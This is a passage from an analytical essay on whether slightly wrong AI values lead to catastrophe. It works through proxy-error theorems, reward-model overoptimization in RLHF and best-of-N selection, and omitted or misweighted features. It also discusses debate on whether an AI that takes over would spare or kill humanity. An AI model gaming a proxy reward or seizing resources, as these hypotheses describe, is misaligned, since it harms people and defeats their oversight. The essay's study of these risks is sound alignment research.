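2. Choose a state whose true value is 0, and add a narrow spike there that rises to 1. Add a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, so that the proxy covers the full scale.
3. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that the probability of a sampled state falling in either is below β.

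The proxy passes, and it reaches its maximum only at the tip of the spike. As any optimizer gains power, it concentrates probability more tightly around that state, where the true value is close to 0.

The result also covers ordinary average error. If α and β are both 0.001, the average difference is below 0.002, because differences above 0.001 have a probability of less than 0.001 and no difference can exceed 1. The all-or-nothing version of the thousand questions is even more extreme, because the proxy and the true value function differ at only two of about 10^301 states. Random sampling would almost never find either state.

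A spike seems an odd thing for training to produce. Cross and colleagues agree that it isn't natural, and say they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. But the spike only has to contain little probability, and in a world with many dimensions a broad bump can do that too. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.5 fills only about 10^−70 of the volume. The proxy's value could rise toward a terrible state over half the cube's width, and uniform random samples would still miss the slope.

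Checking the worst state helps only a little. If there is a single worst state and the researchers test the proxy there, a proxy that passes can't be totally catastrophic. But for every η above 0, some η-catastrophic proxy still passes, because its spike can be right next to the state they checked.

### Why closeness everywhere is hard to guarantee

A guarantee of closeness everywhere would exclude all these proxies, because each has a large error somewhere. But changing one function in a tiny region can raise the largest difference between two functions from almost nothing to 1, while hardly moving the average difference. Any unchecked region could contain such a change, unless there is an independent reason to think the functions can't vary that much.

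*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) measures how many samples it takes to learn a function computed by a common type of neural network. The learner knows the network's size, can choose which inputs to ask about and always gets an exact answer. Even so, guaranteeing a small error at every input, for every network of that size, takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with both the number of input variables and the number of layers. With 15 input variables, seven layers, a modest limit on the network's weights and a maximum error of 1/1024, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If only the average squared error has to be small, a number of samples that grows polynomially with the number of input variables is enough.

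The gap between average and largest error also appears on a small scale. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. Even so, the result would not have been a catastrophe. If the function had been a value function and the network its proxy, the 2ε bound would have limited the loss to 0.38, roughly an eighth of the function's span of about 3 units.

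The theorem covers every function in a very broad class, including those that are hardest to learn. Someone who knows more about the function may need far fewer samples. For example, m samples exactly determine any one-variable polynomial of degree less than m. Human values might have some structure that makes them similarly easy to learn, but developers would have to know what it is and use it in training. A proxy could also happen to be close everywhere, even if no one could prove it.

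Training on human judgments is also harder than the theorem assumes, because people don't give exact answers, especially about states of the world they have never seen.

### Close on the training data

Developers can check a proxy most easily against the cases they have collected. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard way to train language models, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, though it scores responses rather than whole states of the world.

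Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that fitting a reward to human comparisons can succeed while optimizing that reward fails. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that people are more likely to choose an option the more its reward exceeds the alternative's. As the number of comparisons grows, the standard estimate of the weights converges to the true weights, if you measure the error only in the directions in which the compared options differ. But in one problem with four possible actions, taking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expectation relative to the best action, for any number of comparisons above one.

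To see why more data doesn't help, suppose that an inferior action appears in only one comparison, against an action worth 1 unit more. Under this model of choice, people pick the worse of the two about 27% of the time. If they do so here, the estimated reward for the inferior action will be too high, and ten thousand further comparisons among the other actions won't correct it. The mistake will hardly affect how well the reward model fits the data as a whole.

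As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose ranking options by a cautious estimate that subtracts a margin for uncertainty. In the four-action problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This fits the proof of the 2ε bound, since the margin guards against overvaluing actions, though it undervalues those that the data covers poorly. The remedy therefore works well only if the data covers the best actions.

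Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how far an agent can move from the data before a good average fit stops protecting it. Their agent is a language model that generates several responses and uses a reward model to choose among them. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as a root mean square (an average that gives large errors extra weight) over the responses the language model ordinarily produces.

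Any other method of choosing responses has a *coverage coefficient*, C. Each response has a ratio, which is the probability that the new method chooses it divided by the probability that the language model would ordinarily produce it. C is the average of this ratio over the responses that the new method chooses. The average error on those responses is at most ε√C.

Suppose a reward model's average error is low, with an ε of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new method always chooses a response that the language model produces one time in 100, C is 100 and the reward model's error on that response can be as large as 0.1. If the language model produces the response one time in 10,000, C is 10,000 and the error can be as large as 1, the whole scale.

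A better way of using the reward model can't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases in which the regret, compared with a method that has coverage coefficient C, is at least ε√C/4. This holds for C from 16 up to the largest value the language model allows. If ε is 0.01 and C is 10,000, the regret in those cases is at least 0.25.

Average error limits the loss as long as the optimizer stays near the cases used to compute the average. Strong optimization tends to move away from those cases, because the highest-scoring options may be ones that almost never appeared among them.

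The paper analyzes how this happens in *best-of-N* selection, where a language model generates N responses and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Increasing N helps at first, because the batch is more likely to include a good response. After a point it can hurt, because the batch is also more likely to include a bad response that the reward model greatly overvalues. In the worst cases, regret grows roughly as ε√N. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an ε of 0.01 gives a regret of 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.5 at N = 2,500.

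In an experiment on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N, the number of candidate answers, increased, even though the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising. A more cautious method, which limits how far the chosen answers can differ from the language model's usual responses, avoided this decline. Both methods used the same reward model, so the difference came from how they used it.

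### One measure for both premises

Most evidence that neural networks generalize, including the 98.5% test score of the ordinary network in Goldstein's experiment, is an average over new examples. It can show that errors are rare on examples like those in the test, but it can't rule out a terrible error that an optimizer might find. Critics of the volume step can use this evidence to argue that small average errors are more likely than large ones. But the 2ε bound requires a small error at every state, so this evidence isn't enough to apply it.

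Defenders of the fragility step are also constrained by how they measure error. If they call an AI's values slightly wrong because the average error is small, the theorems show that ruin is possible, but they still have to argue that it is likely. If they mean that the error is small at every state, ruin is impossible unless the achievable futures are nearly equal in value. The table shows what follows from each measure.

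| Measure of error | Does a small error limit the loss? | Could training deliver a small error? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference at any state | Yes, to 2ε, even under unlimited optimization | Perhaps, but a general guarantee for neural networks takes an infeasible number of samples |
| Share of states with any error | No. If no state is perfect, one wrong state can be enough | A small share is conceivable, but excluding even one error means checking every state |
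| Average difference over sampled states | No. A catastrophic proxy can pass any such test in the continuous model | Often, if people can judge the sampled states correctly |
| Average difference on the training data | Only while the optimizer stays near well-covered cases | Yes, often, when the data is plentiful and the judgments are reliable |

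## What counts as a catastrophe

A future that loses more than 99% of the value people could have had might contain nobody, or it might contain a hundred billion people living happily around one star while machines use every other star for something else. Many people would call only the future without people a catastrophe, so an argument for large losses of value doesn't by itself show that the disaster they fear would happen.

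In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure the value of futures on a scale. Extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity is worth 0, and the best feasible future, where things go about as well as they realistically could, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A world can be worth less than 0 on this scale, unlike the one in the last section, where 0 was the worst imaginable state.

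| Outcome | Value | What has to be true besides the fragility step |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0 | The AI gains something by removing people, or by ignoring their needs, and doesn't care enough to spare them |
| Survival with most of the possible value lost | Between 0 and 0.5 | People survive |
| A world worse than today's | Below the value of today's world | What people keep is worth less than what they have now |
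| A world worse than an empty one | Below 0 | The AI creates things people regard as bad, as well as neglecting what they regard as good |

In his version of the fragility step, Yudkowsky claims that the future's value will be close to 0. Carlsmith claims only that it will be quite low. Both claims are about lost value, not about who dies. The η-catastrophic proxies of the last section can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on η.

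A future could lose almost all of its potential value and still be better than today's world. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilization starting from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. It would still be vastly better than the present, when people have only one planet.

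### Dividing up the resources

Suppose an AI controls all available resources and gives nearly equal weight to its own aim and to human flourishing. It spends a share *a* on its own aim and a share *h* on human flourishing, so a + h = 1.

If both terms are linear, the AI maximizes 0.51a + 0.49h. Every unit it takes from people adds 0.51 to this sum and subtracts 0.49, so it takes everything and h = 0. If the weights were swapped, people would get everything.

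Now suppose each term has diminishing returns, and the AI maximizes 0.51 ln a + 0.49 ln h. Each small addition of resources raises this total at a rate of 0.51/a if it goes to the AI's own aim and 0.49/h if it goes to people. The AI stops shifting resources when these rates are equal, which happens at h = 0.49. With logarithmic terms, people's share equals their weight, so at weights of 0.99 and 0.01 they get 1%. Even a weight of one billionth would leave them about 20 galaxies, whereas the linear AI leaves them nothing at a weight of 0.49.

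Similar weights don't guarantee similar value functions. The linear AI looks like a near miss because 0.49 is close to 0.51, but if its value function is scaled to run from 0 to 1, it values each division of the resources at 1 − h. A person whose values are linear in h ranks the same divisions in the opposite order.

How bad it is for people to get only 1% of resources depends on how human value scales with resources. If it is linear, they lose 99% of the possible value. If it is *satiable*, meaning that a small amount of resources nearly satisfies it, they may lose almost nothing. For example, if the value of a share h of resources is 1 − e^(−1000h), then h = 0.01 gives 0.99995 out of a maximum of about 1.

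But the logarithm is a generous assumption. As h approaches 0, ln h falls without limit, so this AI would give up almost any amount of its own aim before leaving people with nothing. The last two rows of the table instead use an AI whose own aim is linear and whose concern for people is satiable.

| What the AI maximizes | People's share | Value if human value is linear | Value if it is satiable |
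|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51a + 0.49h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 ln a + 0.49 ln h | 49% | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 ln a + 0.01 ln h | 1% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.99a + 0.01(1 − e^(−1000h)) | 0.23% | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| 0.9995a + 0.0005(1 − e^(−1000h)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the AI cares about people, but it would rather use even the first resources it could give them for its own aim. So whether slight concern protects anyone depends on how much of that aim the AI would have to give up to protect them.

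### Would an AI that cares slightly spare people?

Sparing Earth would probably take only a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10^−10 of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky is answering people who think that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argues that a superintelligence won't give up even a little energy for something it doesn't want.

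That seems right for an AI that gives people zero weight, which would leave them nothing even if sparing them took very few resources. But commenters pointed out that Arnault has given a lot of money to charity, and that the essay doesn't address a stronger argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI may well care a little about people.

Christiano made that argument in the comments on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone. His reasons are that it could use the energy stored in living things, that Earth would freeze once it took the sun's output, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

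Christiano replies that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. The main drawback of keeping Earth livable is slower industrial growth, and he guesses the delay would be about a month. Even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh such a small gain, so the AI's choice depends on whether it has one. He finds it hard to be confident that it wouldn't, because preferences form in messy ways and there are many ways to care a little about the civilization that created you. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on goals like treating fictional characters well.

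He still thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. His main reasons are that AIs at war with each other might need to grab resources quickly, and that an AI too weak to control people might find it easier to kill them. These reasons have little to do with indifference.

Soares answers that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build an optimized imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. In the post itself, he says that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compares this to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which he says is as hard as writing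 Windows 11.

The analogy shows that the table assumes *h* is human flourishing exactly as people understand it. If the AI has a slightly wrong idea of flourishing, a weight of 0.01 leads it to devote 1% of the universe to the wrong thing. The fragility step then applies again within people's share.

But sparing people may require much less than making them flourish. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs trained on human culture could come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such AIs would leave existing people alone without wanting to create more of them or improve their lives. This kind of respect doesn't require a full account of a good life, so the Windows analogy is weaker for survival than for flourishing. It could also go wrong, since an AI might have a strange idea of what leaving someone alone involves.

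Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people an AI takeover would kill in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He thinks that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive will die in expectation, and that human extinction is about 25% likely. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs will have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. If they do, he gives a 20% chance that this motivation won't be enough, for example because the AIs are too impatient to accept a delay or are racing each other to expand.

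A commenter who follows the same reasoning gives no more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little, and only about a 1% chance that they would acquire such a preference in training. Getting that preference right would take so much successful alignment work that a takeover probably wouldn't happen. As a possible example of slight concern, the commenter describes an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it lets people use, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose more value by killing 8 billion people than it could gain from the whole solar system, so it would spare them but never give them another star.

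In this case people survive, but most of the possible value is lost, at least if human value is linear. Greenblatt similarly expects that even the takeovers people survive would probably leave the future much less good. Soares says that humanity's exact fate after a takeover doesn't matter much compared with the loss of everything else the universe could have held. The researcher Carl Shulman objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. He argues that it is misleading to tell them extinction is nearly certain if it isn't.

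Shulman's objection seems correct, and it also applies to the fragility step. That step gives someone with linear values a reason to expect a huge loss, but it doesn't give the same reason for alarm to someone who mainly wants to stay alive, because their survival depends on prices, wars between AIs and very weak preferences.

### Losing most of the value in a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a future that seems wonderful might still lose most of its possible value. They describe a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, Earth's nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering. They call a future *mostly great* if its value is at least 0.5, and they conclude that this one probably isn't, on most plausible moral views.

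A future might go wrong by being too small. If the total amount of wellbeing matters, a civilization around one star misses out on almost all the wellbeing that was possible. Or people might own digital minds that deserve rights, ban the most valuable experiences, or fill space with blissful beings when knowledge and friendship also matter. Some of these mistakes are opposites, so there may be no choice that every reasonable view would accept. The people living in such a future could still be content with it.

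One model treats value as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, about 7% of the value of one better than 99.9% of them (0.48).

But in this model, not every small error is catastrophic. If all five factors are at 0.99, the product is 0.95. Losing most of the value takes a factor near zero or many small shortfalls. With a hundred factors at 0.99 each, the product is 0.37.

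They also argue that satiable values rarely make a great future easy to reach. If the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, humanity's contribution is probably such a small part of the total that value is still roughly linear over the range people can affect. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose a view limits good things and bad things separately and then adds the results. If one star system's worth of good things gets halfway to the upper limit, one star system's worth of bad things may get halfway to the lower one. A single star system's worth of suffering could then prevent a civilization that fills the universe from being mostly great.

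The satiable function in the resource example did not account for this problem. It assigned a value of 0.99995 to people's 1% and counted the AI's 99% as neutral. If the AI's part of the universe contained suffering, the total value could be much lower, or even negative.

A mostly great future is easier to reach on a view that subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the ceiling. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find one implication of this view implausible. It implies that a universe with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad ones would be worth nothing, and that adding one common-sense utopia could make it mostly great.

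Their conclusion also has implications that are hard to accept. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, people should prefer a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future would be worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such views can seem fanatical. Someone who refuses these gambles has a reason to reject the linear view, but still needs to work out an alternative.

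Their essay is also about what happens when nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome, rather than about strong optimization of slightly wrong values. The losses they describe could therefore occur without an AI takeover. If they are right, an AI with slightly wrong values could easily lose most of the possible value, but so could humans if they stayed in control. The harm done by the AI is the difference in value between those two futures, which may be much smaller than the difference between the AI's future and the best one.

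### When closer values do more harm

Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that the loss might not shrink as an AI's values get closer to human ones. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to create beings that can suffer, but one with roughly human values is more likely to create minds, and those minds might have terrible lives if its values are slightly off.

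This could create a *suffering risk*, or s-risk, which is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale (Sotala and Gloor, 2017, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*). A future with that much suffering needn't be worse than an empty one, since it might also contain a great deal of happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three kinds of suffering: the side effects of some large project, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering that arises naturally.

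Tomasik's simplest case is an AI that copies the human value function, V, perfectly except for one wrong sign. It maximizes −V and so creates the worst world it can. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory and independent checks would help to prevent it. But people do make similar mistakes. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign replied to a question about a suspicious email by saying it was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

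A tiny error in a program can flip the sign of a value function, which makes the values hugely wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the flipped function gives a state of value V the value 1 − V, so it is wrong by 1 at both the best state and the worst. This puts it at the far end of the loss curve, where *d* is 1. A small slip in writing values down can therefore be disastrous, but the resulting values aren't slightly wrong in the sense of the last section.

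Tomasik's other case fits better. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from depression or other mental illness. This suffering is much less intense than in the flipped-sign case because it is a side effect.

The invented numbers below, on the last section's scale, show how closer values can lead to a worse result.

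| Possible future | True value | Paperclip AI | Nearly human AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing minds | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips and no minds | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mentally ill minds | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliberate torture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average error | none | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Largest error | none | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| True value after optimization | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The nearly human AI is closer to the true values than the paperclip AI by both measures, yet it creates a world worse than an empty one. By the 2ε bound, an AI whose largest error is below 0.25 can't lose more than the 0.5 the paperclip AI loses. A small average error doesn't guarantee this.

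Tomasik draws the same curve for alignment research. The risk from near misses would be close to zero with no research, because AIs would have goals unrelated to ours, and zero with perfect research. In between, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. The worry also applies to the hope that an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's sunlight essay complains that people who discuss this hope rarely mention that the wrong kind of care could be worse than death.

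Tomasik raises objections to his own argument. An AI that maximizes paperclips might run simulations full of suffering because they are useful, while an AI with nearly human values might at least avoid creating the worst agony. An AI with a distorted idea of consciousness might also create fewer conscious beings than an AI with exactly human values would, and so perhaps less suffering. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses carry more total risk of suffering than the alternatives.

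## Goals that leave out or misweight something people value

A proxy with a thin spike at the worst possible state is ruinous, but it is hard to see why training would produce one. Leaving something out is a much more common mistake. People who care about health count their steps, and a university department that cares about good research counts publications, because these are the parts they can measure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that such omissions are dangerous under strong optimization. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

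This is the strongest non-counting argument for the fragility step. It depends on whether the things people value compete for the same resources, not on how many possible goals are bad.

### Competition for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this argument into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, such as happiness or beauty. The model assumes that:

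- True value depends on every feature and rises whenever one of them rises.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.
- Every feature costs something, so that raising any of them raises the total cost. The agent can reach only states that fit a fixed budget.
- Each feature has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

The agent moves the world through affordable states until the proxy is as high as the budget allows. If the world settles in some final state, every feature that the proxy omits is then at its floor. The proof is short:

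1. Suppose an omitted feature is still above its floor in the final state.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy stays the same, but the cost falls.
3. Spend the savings on a feature that the proxy includes. The new state is affordable, and the proxy is higher.
4. So the agent had not finished, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof compares a state with a neighboring one, so it works for every proxy that omits a feature, whether such proxies are common or rare. It also works if the proxy measures the included features without error.

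*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to a similar result in economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. The paper adds a reason to expect more omissions as AI agents get more tools. The ways a result can be good or bad multiply with combinations of tools, while testers add checks roughly one tool at a time. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. But this growth is an assumption of the paper's model, and the conclusion depends on it.

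Step 2 of the proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always lowers the cost. This fails in the example of the thousand yes-or-no questions, where the agent could settle each question without affecting the others and so would gain nothing by getting an omitted one wrong. The assumption also fails when an omitted feature helps the agent reach its goal. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy. As with boredom, though, this protection lasts only while the feature is useful, and the owner loses that reason once machines can replace the workers.

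In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which x is the amount of happiness in the world and y is the amount of beauty. True value is x + y, and neither x nor y can go below 0. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

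Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The agent cuts y to 0 and spends everything on x, so x and the true value both end up at about 4.25. That is worse than the starting point (3, 3), which is worth 6, but slightly better than (2, 2), which is worth 4.

Minimizing a feature that the proxy omits can even maximize true value. In another of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y, which omits x. Spending the whole budget on y maximizes both the proxy and true value. So we need a further premise to conclude from the minimization theorem that anything has gone wrong.

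### How low value can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every level of true value, the set of states that fit the budget and are worth at least that much, whether or not they meet the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, if you go far enough in any direction, you either exceed the budget or fall below that level of value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under Compactness, optimizing any proxy with an omission can push true value arbitrarily low. For any chosen level, true value will fall to that level or below if any one omitted feature has a low enough floor. Without Compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

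Neth's happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, so we can see this happen by lowering the floor on beauty, y. If y can fall to −10, the agent takes it there, because the proxy counts only happiness, x. This frees enough of the budget to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32. The agent gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, and true value falls to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, true value would be about −95.7.

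Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect Compactness. Suppose the value of spending one more unit of resources on a feature falls toward zero as that feature grows. If an agent keeps moving resources from omitted features to included ones, each transfer will eventually remove more value than it adds. If the transfers can continue forever, the losses add up without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is milder. The designers of a content recommendation system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises at first, then falls below its starting level.

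The best state has all four features at 5, for a total of 20. The proxy's best state has revenue and quality at about 7.07 and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1, a loss of 29%. Lower floors wouldn't make the loss worse, because the square of a negative number is positive, so the agent would save nothing by pushing diversity below 0. This departs from the model, which requires cost to keep falling as a feature falls.

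Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to show that optimizing a proxy does harm, because the theorem depends on low floors. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the agent that starts at (2, 2) leaves the world better off.

Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every value function with a lower bound. Every feasible state is worth at least that bound, and the feasible states go on forever once we ignore the floors. But a proxy can still fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes all values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, so the agent ends up in the same place as before.

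A value function on a scale from 0 to 1 can't go below 0, so the theorem about arbitrarily low value can't apply to it, but nearly all the value can still be lost. On Neth's squeezed scale, the best state is worth 0.999. The state the proxy ranks highest is worth 0.986 if the minimum for y is 0, and 0.003 if the minimum is −10.

How bad an omission is depends on more than the floor. The table varies the number of features and how they combine. In each row, the budget is 10 per feature, costs double as in Neth's example, and the proxy leaves out one feature.

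| True value | Floor of the omitted feature | Best possible | After optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 features | 0 | 6.64 | 4.25 |
| Sum of 2 features | −10 | 6.64 | −5.68 |
| Sum of 100 features | 0 | 332.2 | 330.2 |
| Sum of 100 features | −10 | 332.2 | 320.3 |
| Product of 2 features | 0 | 11.0 | 0 |

If value is the sum of a hundred features, leaving out one that can't fall below 0 loses only 0.6% of the value, because the agent puts the freed resources into the other 99. More complex values can therefore be less fragile, if each part matters only a little. If value is instead the product of the features, a single one falling to 0 destroys all of it. Omitting consciousness is plausibly like setting one factor of a product to zero, while omitting adventure may be more like dropping one term from a long sum.

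### Worse than the best, or worse than today

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that don't depend on how low value can go. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so under this condition it can't lead to the best state.

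Minimal Balance is a modest condition, and Neth supports it by imagining the features as people bargaining over how to divide a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and a good settlement would not leave all the others with nothing. But Minimal Balance shows only that the outcome is worse than the best one. The agent that starts at (2, 2), for example, satisfies the condition and still improves the world.

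To show that optimizing the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are today, Neth needs a condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Starting at (3, 3) meets the condition, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but starting at (2, 2) does not.

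Neth measures the two kinds of loss separately. Ideal proxy loss, or regret, is the gap between the best state and the proxy's best state. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the proxy's best state. In the example, with a floor of 0, the ideal loss is about 2.4 from any start. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, which is a gain, from (2, 2).

To assess how plausible Actual Balance is, Neth returns to the department that counts publications. The department might do better by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it. Similarly, a universe without conscious beings is plausibly worse than the present, however many achievements it contains. A universe of varied, happy and knowledgeable people but no adventure is less obviously worse than the present.

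Actual Balance therefore assumes much of what the fragility step is supposed to establish. It requires that no gain in the included features could make up for losing the omitted one. That seems right for some features, but a defender of fragility has to argue for it one feature at a time.

Actual Balance also doesn't settle how large the loss is. It depends only on how states rank, so it holds whether the final state is slightly or vastly worse than the present. This hardly matters for someone whose values are linear in resources, because the present is so far below what is possible that ending up below it means losing nearly all the possible value. Someone who thinks the present already contains a large share of that value would need a further argument that the loss is catastrophic.

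The theorems also concern where optimization ends. Neth points out that they don't establish how quickly it gets there, so an agent could improve the world for a long time before the losses begin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the losses if they keep updating the proxy as the world changes. To do so, people must notice which features have started to matter more.

### Every feature, at the wrong exchange rate

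Developers could include everything people care about and still weight some features wrongly. Cross and colleagues call the result a *tradeoff proxy*. It rises with every feature people value, but it may trade one feature for another at a different rate than people would.

An agent with a tradeoff proxy wastes no resources and moves toward the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. The danger is that it may end up at a point on the frontier with low true value. Cross and colleagues assume that each feature is bounded across the states that resources allow, and prove that every state on the frontier is the unique optimum of some tradeoff proxy. So some tradeoff proxy leads to a true value of η or less exactly when some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

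The proof relies on the fact that no feasible state beats a frontier state on one feature without losing to it on another. So for a chosen frontier state, we can draw a surface that touches the feasible region only at that state, and along which any gain in one feature means a loss in another. Some tradeoff proxy rates every state on this surface equally and every state beyond it higher. Since no state beyond the surface is feasible, this proxy rates the chosen state above all other feasible states.

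In the paper's example, an AI runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Some proxy for the tradeoff between the two goals will lead the AI to serve as many meals as possible and let customer satisfaction drop to nothing.

In Neth's example, where neither happiness nor beauty can fall below 0, the least valuable points on the frontier are its two corners, each worth 4.25. A proxy that omits beauty also leads to an outcome worth 4.25, so including every feature doesn't improve the worst case.

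But the worst case is a poor guide to slight errors, because the theorem allows any exchange rate, even an absurd one. The table shows the results when the proxy gives happiness its correct weight of 1 and beauty a weight that may be too low. Beauty cannot fall below −10.

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 3.24 | 6.64 |
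| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

Setting the weight on beauty 10% too low loses less than 0.1% of the value, and halving it loses under 3%. The loss becomes serious only when the weight is too low by a factor of ten or more. In this case, a goal that gives at least a little weight to everything is much safer than one that leaves something out.

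This safety depends on each extra unit of a feature using up more of the budget than the last. Suppose instead that the budget is x + y ≤ 6 and that people want both features together, so true value is x × y. The best state is (3, 3), worth 9. A proxy of x + 0.99y includes both features and exchanges them at almost exactly the right rate near that state. But moving a unit from y to x always raises the proxy slightly, so the agent ends at (6, 0), which is worth nothing. The proxy's mistake is to treat the exchange rate as constant, when people would want far more happiness in return for the last of the beauty. Someone who checked the proxy only against small changes from (3, 3) would hardly notice the mistake.

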